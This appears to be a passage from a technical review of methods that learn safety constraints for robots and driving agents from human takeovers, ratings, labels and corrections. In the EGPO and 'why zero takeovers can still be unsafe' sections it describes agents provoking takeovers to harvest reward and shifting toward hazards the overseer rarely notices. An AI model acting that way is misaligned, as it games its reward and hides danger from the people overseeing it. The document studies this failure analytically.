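Other researchers have dropped the assumption that feedback is about the present. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023) contrasts reactive feedback, which is based on the system's current state and action, with proactive feedback, which is based on what the person thinks the system is about to do. *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) treats proactive feedback as a source of constraints.

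### Shields built from ratings

If an overseer's stops depend on their beliefs, a designer could make learning those beliefs the goal. *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022) does this with a shield, a component that restricts the actions available to an agent. People watch examples of the agent's behaviour and rate how safe it looks, rather than interrupting it.

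The shield has an adjustable parameter $\theta$. For a robot moving among people, $\theta$ is the minimum distance it must keep. In a lunar landing game, $\theta$ caps the power of the main engine. An inner loop trains policies under the current shield, and an outer loop shows the results to people and adjusts $\theta$.

Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, sets out the adjustment in detail. People choose from a scale that runs from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe", and the program converts each answer into a value of the parameter. In the landing game, "fine" keeps the current estimate, "very unsafe" lowers the engine limit and "very safe" raises it. The program fits a normal distribution to these values and draws $n$ samples from it, with mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the shield's parameter had mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$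 before, the standard Bayesian update gives

$$\hat{\sigma}_\theta^2 = \frac{1}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \hat{\mu}_\theta = \hat{\sigma}_\theta^2\left(\frac{\mu_\theta}{\sigma_\theta^2} + \frac{n\bar{x}}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose the current limit is 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and four samples of human opinion average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two sources carry equal weight, so the new limit is 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. The loop ends when an update barely changes the distribution.

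However, the designer chooses $n$, and the samples come from the fitted distribution, not from additional people. Drawing more samples reduces the program's uncertainty without adding any new opinions. The loop can therefore settle on a value while the people who gave the ratings still disagree.

In the landing game, safe behaviour meant keeping the main engine at or below 85% power, and simulated people gave the ratings. The limit converged to the right value, and the agent learned faster with the shield than without it. The limit still converged when half the feedback was random, though it took more episodes. Marta and colleagues also ran two user studies with the robot that moves around people, and participants perceived the resulting policies as safe. This shows that the loop can find a level of caution that people accept, which is different from preventing collisions.

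### Is perceived safety the right target?

Marta and colleagues chose perceived safety because methods that prove a robot safe usually assume that its surroundings act against it. A robot that plans for everyone suddenly jumping into its path will hardly move. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem in factories, where robots often have to stop whenever someone enters a fixed zone. But they require both that the robot be provably safe in all possible situations and that the person feel safe.

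When designers choose how far a robot should stay from people it passes in a corridor, they care largely about how those people feel. A robot that makes people flinch is badly designed even if it never touches them. Still, a distance learned in one setting may not suit another. Linard (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, notes that comfortable distances vary with the type of robot and the task, and that perceived safety depends on a person's experience, culture and attitude to technology. People also sometimes trust a machine too much, and their survey answers don't always match their behavior.

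Overtrust is a serious problem for a shield that learns from ratings. Suppose a delivery robot brakes poorly on wet floors, but all the examples show dry ones. People rate its behaviour as "very safe", the program reduces the minimum distance, and the next examples also look fine. The ratings do not reflect the danger until an example includes a wet floor.

McPherson and colleagues infer how a supervisor thinks the robot handles from when the supervisor intervenes. They take several candidate values for the robot's turning ability and, for each, calculate how much clearance the robot had left at every intervention. The average clearance is the supervisor's safety margin, and the spread measures their inconsistency. The method picks the candidate with the smallest spread as the most likely.

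They consider only candidates that make the robot no more agile than it really is. The safe region they learn can therefore be smaller than the physically safe one, but never larger. In a user study, robots that stayed within the learned region caused significantly fewer needless interventions than robots with a standard safety controller ($p = 0.033$).

A shield could follow the same rule by keeping the larger of the distance physics requires and the distance people prefer. Nervous people would then make the robot more careful, but overconfident people couldn't reduce the distance below the physical minimum. This only works if engineers already know the physical limit, and they don't know how to calculate many of the limits they hope to learn from interventions.

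## Takeovers and safety labels as costs in constrained reinforcement learning

Human judgement can enter a constrained Markov decision process through the cost term. If takeovers or safety labels supply the cost, engineers can keep the rest of the algorithm, including the budget and the multiplier that enforces it. They then have to decide what cost to assign to a takeover, or how to spread one label over many steps.

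### A budget for takeovers

In Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), which Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) presented in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, a guardian watches an agent learn to drive in a simulator. The guardian consists of an expert policy $\mathcal{E}$ and a switch. The switch looks up how probable the agent's proposed action $a$ is under the expert policy and compares the result with a threshold $\eta$:

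$$(\hat{a}, \hat{c}) = \begin{cases} (a,\, 0) & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a \mid s) \ge \eta, \\ (a^{E},\, 1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the action the car carries out, $a^E$ is an action drawn from the expert policy, and $\hat{c}$ is the cost. The agent therefore incurs a cost of 1 for every step the guardian drives.

Without that cost, the agent has a good reason to provoke takeovers, because it collects the reward that the guardian earns. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit on takeovers, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, and it never reached its destination once the guardian was gone. They normally set a budget $C$ of 20 takeover steps per episode, which could last up to 1,500 steps. After each round of training, the program computes the overshoot $\delta = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \hat{c}_t] - C$ and sets the multiplier to

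$$\lambda \leftarrow K_p\,\delta + K_i \sum \delta + K_d\, \Delta\delta,$$

where the sum runs over all rounds so far and $\Delta\delta$ is the latest change. This is the damped update from *Responsive Safety*. If takeover steps fall from 35 to 25 per episode, the agent is still over budget, but the last term is already lowering the penalty. With the ordinary update, the success rate in tests was 67% instead of 85%.

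In the main experiments the guardian was a trained policy and not a person. Peng and colleagues had trained it with the simulator's own collision cost, which they doubled, and with extra penalties for dangerous actions. So engineers had already written down the danger that the takeovers were supposed to convey. The agent trained on 100 road scenes and drove without the guardian in 50 others:

| Agent | Success rate | Collision cost per episode |
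|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| The guardian itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, known collision cost | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, known collision cost | 43% | 1.03 |
| Behavioural cloning of the guardian | 57% | 0.13 |

The two Lagrangian agents use standard methods for a CMDP. EGPO clearly outperformed both, although it had help from a guardian that had already been trained at length. The cloned policy had the fewest collisions partly because it drove at only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO. When Peng and colleagues also removed the driving reward, leaving only the takeovers and the guardian's driving to learn from, the agent still succeeded in 79% of episodes.

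They also prove a bound on the expected discounted number of failures while the guardian is present:

$$\hat{V} \le \epsilon \left[\frac{1 + 1/\eta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right].$$

Here, $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the probability that the expert acts unsafely in any state, and $M$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the switch allows. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\eta$ is 0.05 and $M$ is 1, the bound is about $12{,}000\,\epsilon$. The discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the expert's probability of acting unsafely is below 1 in 120 in every state, including those in which a crash is already unavoidable.

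A small extra experiment used a human guardian on a single map. After 15,000 steps, the agent succeeded in 90% of test episodes, with a total collision cost of about 6 during training. SAC-Lagrangian needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, with a total collision cost of about 450 during training.

### A person as the guardian

The same group then built HACO, a version for human guardians, described in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022). A person can't supply a probability for every action, so the program only records when they take over, which may be some time after the mistake. When each takeover had a fixed cost of 1, the agent learned to stay where it started, much as the lander in Pronovost and colleagues' experiment avoided the ground. Li and colleagues explain that a late takeover can penalize the action the agent was taking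 to save itself.

Their solution was to compare the agent's action $a_n$ with the human's action $a_h$:

$$C(s, a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\top} a_h}{\lVert a_n \rVert\, \lVert a_h \rVert}.$$

HACO assigns a cost only at the first step of each takeover. The cost is 0 if the agent's and the human's actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. HACO sets no limit on the total cost, so training subtracts the expected future takeover cost from the value of each action. *UniIntervene++* describes RLIF as also penalizing the start of a takeover, through a negative reward.

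This formula ignores how strong the actions are. If the agent brakes lightly while the human brakes hard, and both steer straight ahead, the cost is zero. The formula also assumes that the human's action is the better one. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that this was true of only 52 to 70% of corrections in their study of simulated robot arms.

HACO's training took about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. Training had about 30 collisions, compared with about 1,800 for SAC-Lagrangian, which learned from the simulator's collision cost. On 50 new scenes without a guardian, HACO reached its destination 83% of the time with 0.79 collisions per episode, compared with 98% and 0.16 for the human expert. So the person made training far safer, but the trained agent still collided about five times as often as the person. It also drove slowly and often gave way at junctions,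 probably because people tend to rescue a car by braking.

### Why zero takeovers can still be unsafe

An agent can reduce its takeover cost by driving more safely, or by being dangerous in ways that the overseer fails to notice. Suppose the agent does dangerous thing $i$ on average $n_i$ times an hour and the overseer notices it in time with probability $q_i$. Leaving aside needless takeovers, the expected number per hour is

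$$\sum_i n_i\, q_i.$$

A pupil driver might drift over the centre line ten times an hour and pass cyclists too closely ten times an hour. The instructor catches 95% of the drifts but only 10% of the close passes, because the cyclists are on the far side of the car, and so takes over 10.5 times an hour on average. If the pupil stops drifting, takeovers fall by about 90%, to 1 an hour, although dangerous acts only halve.

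With a budget of one takeover an hour, the pupil now has no reason to improve further. An agent that maximizes reward may even get worse. If drifting and close passes save equal amounts of time, close passes earn 9.5 times as much reward per takeover, so the agent has an incentive to replace drifting with close passes. The Road Runner agent found the gaps in its blocker through the same kind of search for reward. A budget of zero wouldn't help with a hazard that the overseer never notices, because that hazard adds no takeovers to the total.

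EGPO's guardian shows that a policy can have a low takeover cost and still be unsafe. The guardian would rarely overrule its own actions, so its takeover cost would be close to zero, yet it had an average collision cost of 1.26 per test episode. A falling takeover rate can also mean that the overseer has become tired or trusting. Both driving studies could check whether fewer takeovers meant safer driving because the simulator counted collisions independently of the guardian. On a real road, engineers would need another record of harm, such as near misses measured by sensors.

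### One label for many steps

Overseers can also judge behaviour after it has happened, which removes the time pressure. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) do this with Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). Between rounds of training, an evaluator watches recorded trajectories, cut into segments of $k$ steps, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. RLSF then infers a cost of 0 or 1 for each state-action pair from these labels.

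A segment is safe only if all its steps are safe. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is safe, and $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and 0 for an unsafe one, the natural loss is therefore

$$L^{\text{mle}} = -\,y \log \prod_t p_t - (1-y)\log\Big(1 - \prod_t p_t\Big).$$

This breaks down on long segments. If an untrained network returns 0.5 for each of 500 steps, the product is about $10^{-151}$, and Chirra and colleagues found that the gradients vanished or exploded. They instead give each step the label of its whole segment and train an ordinary classifier:

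$$L^{\text{sur}} = -\sum_t \big[\,y \log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big].$$

The best solution has a simple form. If a state-action pair appears $d_g$ times in safe segments and $d_b$ times in unsafe ones, then

$$p^* = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b},$$

and the pair costs 1 if $p^*$ is below one half.

Suppose a pupil drives a ten-step stretch of road and passes a cyclist too closely at step 7. The evaluator marks the whole trajectory unsafe, so all ten steps have a $p^*$ of 0 and a cost of 1. On a second lap the pupil hangs back at steps 7 and 8 but otherwise does exactly the same, and the evaluator marks this lap safe. The eight shared steps have now appeared once in each kind of segment, so their $p^*$ rises to one half and they no longer cost anything. Only the original steps 7 and 8 remain under suspicion. On a third lap, the pupil repeats the first:

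| Steps of the first lap | $p^*$ after lap 1 (unsafe) | After lap 2 (safe) | After lap 3 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6, 9 and 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the third lap, the eight harmless steps have a cost of 1 again, even though the second lap had shown that they were safe. This would not happen with the original loss $L^{\text{mle}}$, because a single safe label marks every step in the segment as safe. With either loss, distinguishing step 7 from step 8 requires shorter segments or a safe trajectory that includes step 8.

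In slides for the paper, Reddy, Varakantham and Paruchuri say the method assumes that each safe state receives a safe label at least once. The example shows that one safe label is not always enough, because the formula requires a state to appear in safe segments at least as often as in unsafe ones.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, these errors only make the agent too cautious. An unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so it always costs 1. Assuming that the labels cover every state, Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true one. The method can tolerate some missed hazards. An unsafe step that appears in ten segments, three of which the evaluator wrongly labels safe, has a $p^*$ of 0.3 and still costs 1. But if the evaluator misses it in six of the ten, its cost drops to 0. RLSF therefore fails to penalize a hazard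 that people usually overlook, just as a takeover cost does.

### When to ask for a label

To save the evaluator's time, RLSF asks only about novel trajectories. It multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives similar states the same short code. RLSF sends a trajectory to the evaluator if it contains enough states whose codes the evaluator has never seen. The number of questions falls as the agent settles into familiar behaviour. With about 2,000 questions each, this rule led to better agents than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

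The rule checks whether someone has seen a state, but not whether they judged it correctly. Chirra and colleagues argue that the agent will visit areas where the learned cost is too low and receive feedback that corrects it. But if a person has already mislabelled those states, they no longer count as novel, and the program may not request new labels for them. In the experiments, a script that knew the true cost gave all the labels, so this weakness would not have appeared.

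Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF's average over six runs with the best run of a PPO-Lagrangian agent that knew the true cost, which is a fairly demanding comparison. RLSF earned at least roughly 80% of that agent's reward in seven of eleven benchmark tasks. In Point Circle, where a simple robot circles between two boundaries, RLSF earned a reward of 36.4 and was out of bounds for 1.9% of steps, while the PPO-Lagrangian agent earned 45.3 and was out of bounds for 0.4%.

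RLSF needed few labels only in the simpler tasks. For seven tasks that limited a robot's position or speed, one label per episode was enough, and the evaluator judged between about 650 and 4,200 episodes. The tasks with obstacles and the separate driving scenarios needed a label for every state. Contact with a small obstacle is so brief that a label on a long segment gives little information about when the contact happened, and an untrained driving agent was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe. In Point Goal, where the robot must avoid obstacles, RLSF used 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps, or about 7.9 million labels. A person giving one label every tenth of a second, which Saunders and colleagues considered the human limit, would need nine days without a break.

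### Learning the cost and the budget together

RLSF still needs a designer to set the budget. The method TraCeS, which Low and Kumar (2025) introduce in *TRACES*, learns from trajectories whose labels show only whether the total cost went over an unknown budget. It splits the probability that a trajectory is safe into one factor per step:

$$\hat{P}(\text{safe}) = \prod_t \hat{P}^{\Delta}_t, \qquad \hat{P}^{\Delta}_t = \frac{\hat{P}(\text{safe up to } t)}{\hat{P}(\text{safe up to } t-1)}.$$

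If the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at some step, that step gets a factor of 0.5. No factor can exceed 1, so good driving later never makes up for a violation. With $\psi$ equal to 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for an unsafe one, training minimizes

$$-\,\psi \log \prod_t \hat{P}^{\Delta}_t - (1-\psi)\log\Big(1 - \prod_t \hat{P}^{\Delta}_t\Big).$$

This loss has the same form as the one Chirra and colleagues abandoned. Low and Kumar pretrained their network on trajectories of varying length from an existing dataset until it was about 95% accurate. The shorter trajectories may have helped keep training stable.

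Each factor depends on a summary of everything that has happened so far, which changes how credit is assigned in the cyclist example. The second lap is safe, so all its factors must be close to 1. Steps 1 to 6 have the same history on the first lap, so their factors must be close to 1 there too, and the third lap can't change that. Steps 9 and 10 follow a different history on the first lap, so the blame there could fall anywhere from step 7 to step 10.

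To train the agent, Low and Kumar take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum that an ordinary CMDP method can handle:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \hat{P}^{\Delta}_t\Big] \ge \log d.$$

They set $d$ to 0.9, aiming for at least 90% of trajectories to be safe. The budget is then $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$, and a step that halves the probability of safety has a cost of 0.69, more than six times the budget. Without the discount $\gamma$, staying within the budget would guarantee an average estimated probability of safety of at least 0.9. The discount weakens this guarantee because later violations count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a violation 500 steps into the episode counts for less than 1% of its full cost.

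Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on twelve tasks with a true budget of 25, again using labels generated by a script. The table shows reward followed by true cost for five of the tasks, averaged over eight runs. The first column shows results for a PPO-Lagrangian agent that had access to the true cost and budget, while RLSF had access only to the budget.

| Task | Known cost | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
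| Point Circle 1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 in all twelve tasks. The agent that had access to the true cost exceeded 25 in five of them, so it isn't a particularly reliable standard of safety. An average below 25 doesn't show that 90% of trajectories were safe. In Walker2d, where the average was 24.1, many trajectories probably exceeded 25.

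The learned costs were usually highest in the five steps just after the running total passed 25. This is a sensible way to predict the label, but the earlier steps that brought the total to 25 received little of the cost, so the learned costs give people little help in identifying which behaviors to correct.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for old logs in which a stop ended each unsafe run and nobody can add labels. A network predicts from the run so far whether it will end in a stop, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the pupil pulls out to overtake, that step costs 0.5. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to 1 for a stopped run and 0 for any other. This gives the agent earlier warning and, without discounting,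 leaves the best policy unchanged.

In simulated highway driving and a robot-arm task, the method reduced violations roughly fivefold. It was also more robust than two simpler methods when the researchers shifted the stops by up to 15 steps or flipped a fifth of the labels. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the costs reflect statistical association, not causation. For example, heavy rain might raise the predicted danger, so the step when it starts would get a cost regardless of what the agent did.

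A program supplied the stops in this study too. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which learns from segment comparisons and whole-trajectory labels, also used the benchmark's cost function as its labeller, to study the algorithm separately from labelling errors. That is a reasonable test, but human errors are unlikely to resemble randomly flipped labels. People tend to miss the same hazards repeatedly, and more labels from the same person won't correct that.

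### Reusing a learned cost on another robot

EGPO and HACO were both tested on roads the agent had not trained on. HACO was also trained in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested in another, where it succeeded 35% of the time with 11.8 violations per episode. An ordinary PPO agent had the same success rate but 80.8 violations per episode. These tests measure how well a policy generalizes, not whether its cost can train another agent. Both methods learn to predict future takeovers, but the predictions depend on what the current agent will do next, so they would not be valid for a different agent.

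Chirra and colleagues did test a learned cost on another agent. They took the cost that RLSF had learned with Point, a simple robot, and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control, without collecting any new labels. They repeated this for two tasks and compared the results with a Doggo that trained on the true cost:

| Task | Measure | True cost | Cost learned with Point |
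|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Reward | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Steps in violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal | Reward | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal | Cost (budget 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

Doggo was slightly safer with the transferred cost and earned 17 to 26% less reward. The result in Circle fits RLSF's tendency to treat some harmless states as unsafe. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the differences in Goal may be due to chance.

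The learned cost function could transfer between robots because Chirra and colleagues excluded the robot's speed and acceleration from the function's inputs. It used only the sensor readings for goals, boundaries and obstacles, which determine whether the robot is in violation in both tasks. On the road, many limits also depend on the vehicle. If a cost function learned in a small car leaves out speed and braking, it will treat the same gap as safe for a loaded lorry. If it includes them, it will have to score combinations of weight and stopping distance that no evaluator has labelled.

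## Learning a planner's safety constraint from directional corrections

If a planner works out a vehicle's braking distance, the constraint doesn't have to include it. In model predictive control (MPC), where a robot replans after every action, engineers give the planner a task cost to minimize and a constraint that every planned trajectory must satisfy. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning that constraint from directional corrections a person gives while the robot is moving.

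The program uses only the direction of each nudge. If a driving instructor tugs the wheel to the left, it records "left" and ignores how hard the tug was. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, had already used this kind of feedback to learn a task cost. Earlier methods also used the size of a correction and assumed that the corrected motion was better than the original. This assumption is harder to satisfy as the robot improves. If a car is 10 cm too far to the right, moving it 30 cm to the left makes its position worse, although left was the right direction. A direction is valid if a small step that way would help, and half of all possible directions meet this condition however close the robot is to the ideal.

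### From a nudge to an inequality

The constraint is a weighted sum of features of the planned trajectory $\xi$:

$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \le 0.$$

Engineers choose the features $\phi$ in advance, and the program finds the weights $\theta$. The first feature's weight is fixed at 1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the constraint unchanged.

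The planner minimizes the task cost $J$ plus a penalty for coming close to the limit:

$$B(\xi, \theta) = J(\xi) - \kappa \ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big).$$

As the trajectory approaches the limit, $g_\theta$ rises towards zero and the penalty grows without bound, so the planner keeps some distance from the limit. The constant $\kappa$ sets how much task performance the planner gives up for that distance.

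Now suppose the person corrects the robot in direction $a$. Xie and colleagues assume two things about the person's own weights $\theta_H$:

$$\langle a, \nabla B(\xi, \theta_H)\rangle \le 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_{\theta_H}(\xi) < 0.$$

The first inequality means that a small step in direction $a$ would not make the plan worse by the person's standards. The second means that the plan was still safe by those standards when the person corrected it. Multiplying the first inequality by $-g_{\theta_H}(\xi)$, which is positive because of the second, makes it linear in the weights. Each correction therefore gives two linear inequalities, and the program discards all weights that violate either.

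The first cut always passes through the program's current guess. The plan is already the best one for that guess, so someone with exactly those weights would gain nothing from a small change to it in either direction. A correction therefore shows which side of that cut the person's weights are on.

### Two corrections in a driving lesson

Suppose a car has to learn how much room to leave when it passes cyclists and parked cars. Its constraint is

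$$-1 + \frac{\theta_1}{d_1} + \frac{\theta_2}{d_2} \le 0,$$

where $d_1$ is the planned gap to the nearest cyclist and $d_2$ the gap to the nearest parked car, both in metres. When only a cyclist is nearby, the last term is close to zero and the constraint becomes $d_1 \ge \theta_1$. So $\theta_1$ is the minimum gap for cyclists, and $\theta_2$ is the minimum gap for parked cars. Each could be anything from 0 to 2 metres, which gives a square of possible weights with an area of 4. The program starts in the middle, at 1 metre for both.

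The car approaches a cyclist and plans to pass at 1.6 metres, because the penalty keeps it well outside its 1-metre minimum. The instructor steers further away. Someone with a minimum of 1 metre would not have corrected this plan, so the instructor's minimum must be at least 1 metre. By the second assumption, the plan was still acceptable, so the minimum must be below 1.6 metres.

The car next approaches a row of parked cars, which it plans to pass at 1.5 metres. The instructor steers closer to them, so the minimum distance here is at most 1 metre. The second assumption only shows that the minimum is below 1.5 metres, which the 1-metre bound already implies.

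| | Cyclist minimum | Parked-car minimum | Area left | Next guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0–2 m | 0–2 m | 4 | 1 m, 1 m |
| After the first correction | 1–1.6 m | 0–2 m | 1.2 | 1.3 m, 1 m |
| After the second correction | 1–1.6 m | 0–1 m | 0.6 | 1.3 m, 0.5 m |

Two tugs on the wheel removed 85% of the possibilities. The second made the car less cautious, which the method allows because $B$ includes the task cost as well as the safety penalty. If the cyclist had been riding beside the parked cars, both weights would have mattered, and the cut would have been a slanted line.

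### Why the guess should be in the middle

After a few cuts, the remaining region is an irregular polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The next cut passes through the current guess, so if the guess is near a corner, the cut may remove only that corner. Xie and colleagues therefore guess the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, which standard optimization software can find quickly. By a theorem from earlier work, a cut through this point leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of the volume when there are $r$ weights. The share left after $i$ corrections is therefore at most $(1-1/r)^i$, a bound that shrinks geometrically.

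The person is presumably content with a small range of weights. If that range contains a ball of radius $\rho$, and every correction satisfies the two assumptions, no cut ever removes any of the ball. The region can't become smaller than something it contains, so the guess must reach an acceptable value within

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\, \rho^r / \mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil$$

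corrections. Here $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and $\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)$ is the volume of the starting box.

For two weights the theorem is slightly too optimistic. If the remaining region is a triangle, a cut through the centre parallel to one side can leave five ninths of the area, which is more than half. This makes little practical difference. In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the formula gives a limit of 16 corrections, and 19 would be enough even if every cut left five ninths. (The published figure is 17.28, which omits the factor $\pi$ in the area of a disc.)

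The number of weights matters much more. The table compares the formula with the number of corrections used in three tests. For the drone, the limit assumes that acceptable weights fill a ball whose radius is a tenth of the box's width.

| Test | Weights | Limit from the formula | Corrections used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, simulated person | 2 | 16 | 11.8 on average |
| Two-link arm, simulated person | 5 | 69 | 25–30 |
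| Drone game, real people | 20 | about 970 | 15.7 on average |

With 20 weights, each correction is only guaranteed to remove 5% of the volume, so 16 corrections could leave 44% of it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why people could teach the drone so quickly. Real cuts probably remove far more than the worst case, and many different weights may produce acceptable flights. The choice of centre may matter more for the proof than for the speed of learning. When the researchers picked each guess at random from the remaining region, the pendulum task took 11.9 corrections on average, almost the same as before, though the number varied more between runs.

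### Comparison with stop-feedback, and the claim to be first

On the pendulum, a method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240 corrections on average, roughly twenty times as many as Safe MPC Alignment. Xie and colleagues also adapted the stop-feedback method of Poletti and colleagues, using a different formula for the probability of a stop. The adapted method failed to find the right weights when the simulated person made corrections far from the safety limit, while Safe MPC Alignment remained accurate. But the simulated person always satisfied the two assumptions behind the cuts, so the test favoured Safe MPC Alignment, which relies on them.

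Xie and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first method to learn safety constraints from human feedback, but their choice of baseline seems inconsistent with this claim. The stop-feedback paper had appeared a year earlier with "learning constraints" in its title, and the Atari blocker had learned a constraint from human blocks in 2017. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, another method from 2024, as learning a reward and a constraint together from preference data. In their conclusion, Xie and colleagues claim more narrowly that theirs is the first *certifiable* method for learning safety constraints online from human feedback. This is easier to defend, since the earlier methods had no comparable limit on the number of corrections. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), which applies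 a statistical technique for controlling error rates to the same general problem, cites both the stop-feedback paper and Safe MPC Alignment.

### Two games and a watering pot

Fifteen students at Arizona State University tested the method with real corrections in two computer games. In one, they used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a narrow gate. In the other, they taught a robot arm to reach through a slot. Each student played ten trials of each game. A drone trial succeeded if the drone flew through the gate to its targets six times in a row without a collision. A trial in either game failed if the student gave up or needed more than 25 corrections.

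The same students then taught a real Franka arm to carry a watering pot past a sink while pouring water into it. They corrected the arm by pushing it, and the program used the direction the arm's hand had moved. Each student had five trials of up to 15 corrections. The pot's nozzle stayed sealed until the student was satisfied with the motion.

| Task | Trials | Success rate | Corrections in successful trials |
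|---|---|---|---|
| Drone game | 150 | 89.3% ± 7.7% | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Arm game | 150 | 89.3% ± 11.2% | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
| Pouring with a real arm | 75 | 84.0% ± 16.7% | 6.9 ± 3.3 |

These are good results for so little teaching, and the program took only about 0.15 seconds to update the constraint in the games. Xie and colleagues suggest that pouring took fewer corrections because many motions were acceptable and the students could see the real arm better than one on a screen. The students had also practiced for 20 trials by then, and the lower cap on corrections excluded long trials from the average.

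The success rate in the pouring study is limited evidence of safety. A trial counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water ended up in the sink. This criterion ignores how much landed elsewhere, which is what matters for the corrosive and toxic liquids that Xie and colleagues use to motivate the task. The study also didn't compare the method with another way of teaching the arm, so it doesn't show how many corrections people would have needed with an alternative.

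In the drone study, all three targets were higher than the gate, so the drone was always climbing when it reached the gate, and most corrections came near the top edge. When the researchers averaged the learned weights and plotted the resulting constraint, it matched the gate's top edge but little of the rest. They expect a drone with this constraint to fail if its target is below the gate. The students had been satisfied because nothing in their trials exposed the error. The limit $K$ on corrections doesn't protect against this, because a person can't correct a mistake that the robot has had no occasion to make. Xie and colleagues recommend training with more varied targets.

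### One wrong correction

Every cut is permanent, even if the correction behind it was a mistake. If the instructor in the driving example had accidentally steered towards the cyclist, the program would have ruled out any minimum gap above 1 metre, and no later correction could have restored those values. Xie and colleagues say wrong corrections were the main reason for failure in the user studies. In one drone trial, a student mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and never managed to correct the flight path.

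The theory allows for some mistaken corrections, because the program can average several corrections before making a cut, and only the average has to point the right way. In the games, though, the program updated the constraint as soon as it detected a correction. The researchers suggest loosening each cut slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections first.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, gives a more systematic solution for a related problem. Its method learns a reward by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. Xie and colleagues prove that with ordinary cuts, a single false answer permanently excludes the person's true reward. They therefore collect answers in batches, assume that up to a set share of each batch is wrong, and keep any candidate reward that disagrees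 with no more than that share of the answers. This method also works with neural networks, whereas the 2024 method needs a weighted sum. Applied to safety corrections, the same idea would tolerate an occasional mistake by the instructor, but the car would need more corrections to learn the same limit. It would also have to keep driving under an uncertain constraint while it collected each batch.

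### Was the plan still safe?

The second assumption, that corrections come while the robot is still safe, is reasonable for the robot's current state, because people correct a car before it crashes. But the inequality applies to the planned trajectory, and people often step in because of where the robot is heading. Suppose the instructor wants 1.8 metres between the car and a cyclist. The car, still 30 metres behind, plans to pass at 1.6 metres, and the instructor steers away. The car is safe at that moment, but its plan isn't acceptable to the instructor. The program nevertheless sets the minimum below 1.6 metres, which rules out the correct value.

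How often this happens depends on the design. In the pendulum test, the constraint applied only to the next predicted state, so the current position and the plan were almost the same. In the drone game, the features ignored the first five predicted steps and added up the later ones, so the assumption was about the future. Xie and colleagues started both games with a very cautious constraint that kept the robot away from the gate or slot until the student had made a few corrections. This makes the early plans more likely to be acceptable.

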